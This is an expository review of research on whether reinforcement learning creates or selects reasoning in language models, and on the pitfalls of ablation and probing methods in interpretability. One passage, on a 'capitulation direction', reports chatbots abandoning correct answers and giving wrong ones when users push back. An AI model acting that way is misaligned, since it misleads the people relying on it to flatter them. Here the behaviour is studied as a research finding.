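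Reinforcement learning has made the model far more useful, but Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems it can solve often narrows as training continues. They also measured how likely the base model was to generate the trained model's reasoning, and concluded that the base model could already have produced it. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses at a question have a 63% chance of including the correct answer. The analysis of the reasoning therefore matters more than the scores, at least on tests with short answers.

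Imitating a stronger model, known as *distillation*, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve. Results from DeepSeek-AI fit this, although they count single attempts. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it instead imitated 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, the successor of R1-Zero. Unlike reinforcement learning, which has to start from what the model itself writes, distillation brings in reasoning from outside the model.

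### Controlling the pretraining as well

All these studies start from models whose pretraining data is enormous and mostly secret. A team can show that a base model has a habit, but it can't show where the habit came from or prove that the model lacks an ability. The remedy is for the team to pretrain its own model.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on general mathematical text mixed with varying amounts of several question-and-answer datasets. The datasets have recognisable styles, such as working out answers in code or in prose, so the researchers could tell which one a response resembled. Reinforcement learning strengthened one style and almost eliminated the others. Training on easy school problems also improved performance on harder competition problems, though less on AIME. The experiment directly shows that reinforcement learning can select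 among ways of answering inherited from pretraining. We can only suspect this of R1-Zero, because its corpus is secret. The experiment does not establish whether the model also got better at reasoning within the surviving style.

Synthetic problems allow a sharper test because researchers can decide exactly how hard the problems in pretraining are. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) used such problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reuses their task and explains how it works. A program draws a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, then turns the graph into a word problem. For example, Ann has 3 apples, Ben has 2 more than Ann, and Cara has as many as Ann and Ben together. Ben's number depends on Ann's, and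 Cara's depends on both, so the graph has three arrows. The number of arrows measures the problem's difficulty.

The program can also check every step of a solution, so a lucky guess doesn't count. If the pretraining problems have at most a certain number of arrows, the researchers know the model has never seen a longer problem. They can also tell the same problem as a different kind of story, which lets them distinguish learning a longer chain of reasoning from learning to apply it in a new setting.

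Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning can add an ability under fairly narrow conditions. It helped models solve problems somewhat harder than any in their pretraining, even when every model had many attempts at each problem. It added little new ability on problems that pretraining already covered, or on problems far beyond them. It worked on problems set in a new kind of story only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that kind. Adding *mid-training*, an intermediate stage on data closer to the final task, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

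These conditions may explain why researchers using different models reached opposite conclusions. If a base model already solves the test problems occasionally, reinforcement learning can only make it more reliable, while a model that never solves them earns no reward to learn from. New ability appears between these extremes, where the model succeeds often enough to learn but still has something left to learn. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* supports this by proving, for a simplified model, that rewarding only the final answer can lead to step-by-step reasoning, but only if the training data includes enough easy problems.

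The abilities that emerged this way still build on pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), models learn sequences in which the output of each step is the input of the next. They then face problems with too many steps to write out in the 256 tokens allowed, so they have to find a more compact strategy to solve them. The paper describes reinforcement learning as selecting, compressing and consolidating strategies, with the pretraining data influencing which ones are available.

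Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, had them imitate synthetic reasoning, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the prediction error at the end of pretraining was a good guide to final performance. Models with more pretraining also improved faster, and a model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. All the chess models learned from human games, so the study can't separate the benefit of human play from that of more pretraining. Replacing half of the human games with self-play games would help separate them.

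Controlled pretraining gains precision by giving up realism. These models are small, and a program wrote the arithmetic problems, so the models inherit only a stand-in for human text.

### Selecting skills and creating them

The strongest argument that reinforcement learning selects behaviour the base model already has is that a model learns only from responses it produces itself, so it can't be rewarded for a correct response it never produces. The behaviour that DeepSeek credited to the reward was already present in the base model. Llama gained much more when it already showed the right behaviours before reinforcement learning, and Qwen gained even from rewards that carried no information. Given enough attempts, base models also solve the problems that trained models solve.

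*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites two studies that add to this case. In one, beginning a response with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the Qwen3 model, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The other found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours that their base models already had.

The best argument that reinforcement learning creates new abilities is that, although the model inherits the parts of a solution, putting them together is a new ability. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half of the time. It then completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the whole solution 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training a model on simple subtasks it can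 already solve enables it to construct complex solutions that were absent before. The best evidence for this argument is Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment, because the researchers knew that the longer problems were new.

Comparing a base model with its trained version is informative only for a stated number of attempts. A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so the fact that a base model can produce a solution doesn't show that the trained model inherited the skill. A Go program that plays at random also has some chance of playing a perfect game, but nobody concludes that AlphaGo Zero inherited its skill from its random weights. Training could have selected a skill that the base model shows once in 100 attempts, but a skill that would take a billion attempts to appear is effectively absent from the base model.

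Researchers still disagreed in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues almost word for word in its title, and claims that problems arranged in order of difficulty can take a model beyond its base. One would expect this if new abilities appear just beyond what a model can already do, because a curriculum can keep extending that limit. Yue and colleagues criticised the methods of 2025 and did not argue that reinforcement learning could never do better. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) calls the question debated, and its subtitle credits reinforcement learning with "a few decisions the base model would not make".

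The evidence favours selection as the explanation for R1-Zero's self-checking. The habit existed in DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the reward probably made it more common. It is still unknown whether a reward for correct answers could produce self-checking in a language model that had never seen examples of it. To find out, a team would have to remove passages in which writers notice and correct their own mistakes from a pretraining corpus and pretrain new models on the rest, with the usual controls. The team would then have to reward these models, over thousands of steps, for correct answers to problems they can sometimes solve. If the models began to check their work, they might use words quite unlike "wait" to do so.

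## Tests on a finished model

Few researchers can afford to pretrain new models with one ingredient missing, but anyone can download a finished model and experiment on it. A test-time ablation can show what structure the model uses now, but it can't show on its own where that structure came from. If two training runs, one with human text and one without, ended with exactly the same weights, every experiment on the two finished models would give the same results.

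Such experiments can still help show where a structure came from, because if a model doesn't use the structure for a task, there is little reason to think the task caused the model to learn it. But even the narrower question of what a model uses is harder to answer than it looks.

### What to put in place of a part

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and an *MLP block*, which processes each position in the text separately. Every part adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later parts read. Later parts still need an input, so researchers who remove a part must replace its output. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the part's average output over many inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its output for another input picked at random.

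In an invented example, one part of a model outputs 8 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural. The two kinds of subject are equally common. The rest of the model subtracts 10 from this output to get d, then gives a plural verb a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The loss in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct verb, so lower is better.

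| Output of the part | Probability of the correct verb, singular subject | Probability of the correct verb, plural subject | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (8 or 12) | 88% | 88% | 0.13 |
| Zero (0) | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% | 5.00 |
| Mean (10) | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Resampled (8 or 12 at random) | 88% or 12% | 88% or 12% | 1.13 |

All three replacements remove the same information, but the loss rises by 0.57 with the mean, 1.00 with resampling and 4.87 with zeros. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that explain the difference. *Deletion* removes what the part conveyed about the input, while *spoofing* inserts false information. In the example, d was always 2 or −2 during training, and zeroing sets it to −10, so the model acts as if every subject were far more singular than any in its training data.

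Zeroing does so much harm because training fitted the later calculation to the part's usual output of about 10. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as a mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across the chosen inputs. If those inputs are all English sentences, the ablated part can still convey that the text is English. The result therefore depends on which inputs researchers average over or sample from.

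Neither alternative is completely natural, because the part in the example never outputs 10 and a resampled output may contradict what other parts convey about the same sentence. Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a part's output with whichever constant harms the model least. They tested it on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median head or MLP block, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zeroing, 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of using the mean. Since the optimal constant also carries no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute the rest of those larger effects to spoofing.

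The methods don't always rank in this order. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared them in language and image models. Resampling usually did the most damage, and each method did the least damage in at least one setting.

### An audit of attention heads

An audit, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026), shows how easily such an experiment can go wrong. Huang zeroed GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time and measured how well the model could still copy. In each test, the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth.

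The existing program that Huang audited was meant to remove one head at a time, but it removed part of every head's contribution. Each layer of GPT-2 small puts the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a twelfth of the numbers after the mixing, while Huang's corrected version zeroes a head's numbers before it. The two versions' measured effects were almost uncorrelated (0.06), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

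The choice of score also matters. Huang used addition as a comparison task, and GPT-2 small got none of the sums right. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it would have shown no damage from any ablation. On the copying task, the model was right 99.5% of the time, and ablating a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall in both cases.

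To avoid selecting heads by luck, Huang picked the five with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with two controls, drawing five other heads 1,000 times for each.

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability on the copying task |
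|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of the random draws had as large an effect as the selected heads. The layer-matched control is useful because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where any damage might disturb everything that follows. The selected heads had a much larger effect than other heads in the same layers, so their position doesn't explain the difference.

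But the heads don't seem to be specifically for copying. Zeroing them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums, by about two-thirds as much. Random heads matched or exceeded the 0.139 difference between the two tasks often enough to leave doubt (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads did affect copying significantly more than addition (p = 0.001).

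Addition is a weak comparison task, because GPT-2 small can't do it. A head may change the probability of a correct sum without contributing to any skill at arithmetic. Huang also didn't repeat the experiment with mean or resample ablation, so some of the effect on copying may be spoofing.

A similar problem with specificity appears in newer models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. A *circuit* is a small set of parts that is supposed to be responsible for a behaviour. For most of their six tasks, ablating the task's circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and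 5.4 points with another. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zeroing.

The two methods also identified largely different parts as important. On a scale from 0 (no parts in common) to 1 (identical), their circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while circuits that the first method found for two different tasks scored 0.56. Circuits made of individual units in the MLP blocks were much more specific to their tasks. But typically only about 4% of the units that mattered for one example were in the set that recurred across examples.

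A part that matters for copying may therefore matter for everything. Its importance is then no evidence that a demand to copy produced it.

### When other parts compensate

A small effect can be as misleading as a large one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's *direct effect*, how much its own output raises the score of the word the model chooses, and its *total effect*, how much that score falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

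One reason is that a later attention layer often contributed more after the ablation than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

The second reason, which only looks like repair, is that a later part had been cancelling some of the ablated part's effect and stops when that part is removed. Suppose one part adds 1 to a word's score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, so that together they add 0.3. If researchers ablate the first part, the later part no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other part has taken over the first part's work. Late MLP blocks in the model often behaved like this. At the middle layers, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost score.

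Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models and found self-repair on ordinary text rather than factual prompts. The repair was partial and very uneven, and sometimes it overcompensated. They traced perhaps 30% of it to layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so rescaling the stream to a standard size enlarges the remaining contributions. This part of the repair is a side effect of the ablation, and zeroing the head's output tends to cause it most strongly. They advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

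Later work suggests that layers also counteract one another in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined seven families of language models and found that in five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. Ablating a layer in such a model also removes the reason for the next layer's correction, so the effect may look small even if the layer did a lot.

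A weak effect from ablating a part is therefore poor evidence that the part is idle, as it was in Lashley's experiments on rats. Measuring the part's direct effect as well can reveal a contribution that ablation misses, and ablating the part together with its suspected backup can show whether the two can replace each other. But when another part compensates fully, there may be no single answer to how important the first part is. The same overdetermination makes it hard to divide credit between a task and human data.

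Self-repair has no obvious task demand behind it, because parts of a model don't go missing in normal use. Earlier researchers suspected that it came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off units, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would make backups useful then. Rushing and Nanda think some self-repair may be a by-product of other mechanisms. So a structure can recur across many models without anyone knowing what demand, if any, produced it.

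### What a successful probe leaves open

Probes leave more room for error than ablations, because a probe may learn the task itself. Suppose researchers train a probe to read a word's part of speech from a network's activity. If the activity only identifies the word, the probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun, even if the network has no representation of nouns.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. In a *control task*, every word in the vocabulary receives a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity on ELMo, a language network from 2018, using probes that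 identified 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost anything, so we can infer little about ELMo from its success. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

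Other researchers accepted the need for a control but criticised this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, which reduces the task to trivial memorisation. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because a result based on only one of them is easy to game. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model and found that it learned the random labels with 74% accuracy. This made the probe look unselective, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions whether random labels measure only what the probe itself has learned.

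Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict, from a model's activity at some point in its reasoning, whether copying that activity into another run will lead to a correct answer. Whether the copying works depends partly on how early in the reasoning the activity occurs, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they must read something besides position.

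Even a selective probe may find information that the network's task never required. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares networks that needed a grammatical property, such as verb tense or whether the subject is plural, with networks whose training data made the property irrelevant. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. Earlier training on other text can't explain this, because it happened even when the networks had learned their word representations from scratch. The information was in the input, and the task didn't force the networks to discard it.

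An ablation can test whether a network uses what a probe finds. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied chatbots that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. They looked for a direction in each model's activity that separates cases where the model gives in from those where it holds firm. They scored the direction by how often it ranks a case of giving in above a case of holding firm, where guessing scores 50%. They then removed that direction from the residual stream at every layer in three of the models.

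| Model | Score of the direction | Change in the rate of switching to a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 63% | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71% | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 78% | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

All three directions scored significantly better than chance, but only the one in Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model had a clear effect when the researchers removed it. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's score predicts whether the model uses it. Three models are little evidence for such a rule, and the interval for the smallest model is wide enough to include an effect as large as Qwen's. The result for Llama is better evidence that a model can contain information without using it in this way. Even for the Qwen model, the experiment doesn't show whether the habit of giving in came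 from human conversations or from later training that rewarded agreement.

### Features that are easy or already there

A network may represent one feature more strongly than another for reasons unrelated to how much its task needs either. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on artificial data in which two features predicted the answer equally well. The trained networks represented one feature more strongly, usually the one that was easier to decode with a linear probe before training. An easy feature that predicted the answer only weakly sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted it better.

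Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features that all mattered for the output. Even when a network had learned all the features equally well, the simpler ones and those learned first tended to take up more of its activity. A researcher who ranked features by prominence would therefore misjudge what the task demands.

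Methods for finding features without a list of human concepts also need a baseline. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers then try to identify what each feature responds to, often using another language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) found that features from transformers with random weights had interpretability scores similar to those from trained transformers. The structure of the text probably explains this, as with the random copy of BERT that sorted film reviews. A high score is therefore no evidence that training produced the features, although a trained model's features may differ in ways the score doesn't measure.

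The corrections between layers that Patrawala and colleagues found pass this kind of test. They examined copies of three OLMo models saved at different stages of pretraining. OLMo 7B had no consistent pattern of corrections 5% of the way through training. By 21%, the pattern had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it then spread and grew stronger. Training must therefore have produced it, starting before the model was trained as an assistant. But GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models also learned to predict text and don't have the pattern, so learning to predict text evidently isn't enough to produce it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may explain why only some models develop it.
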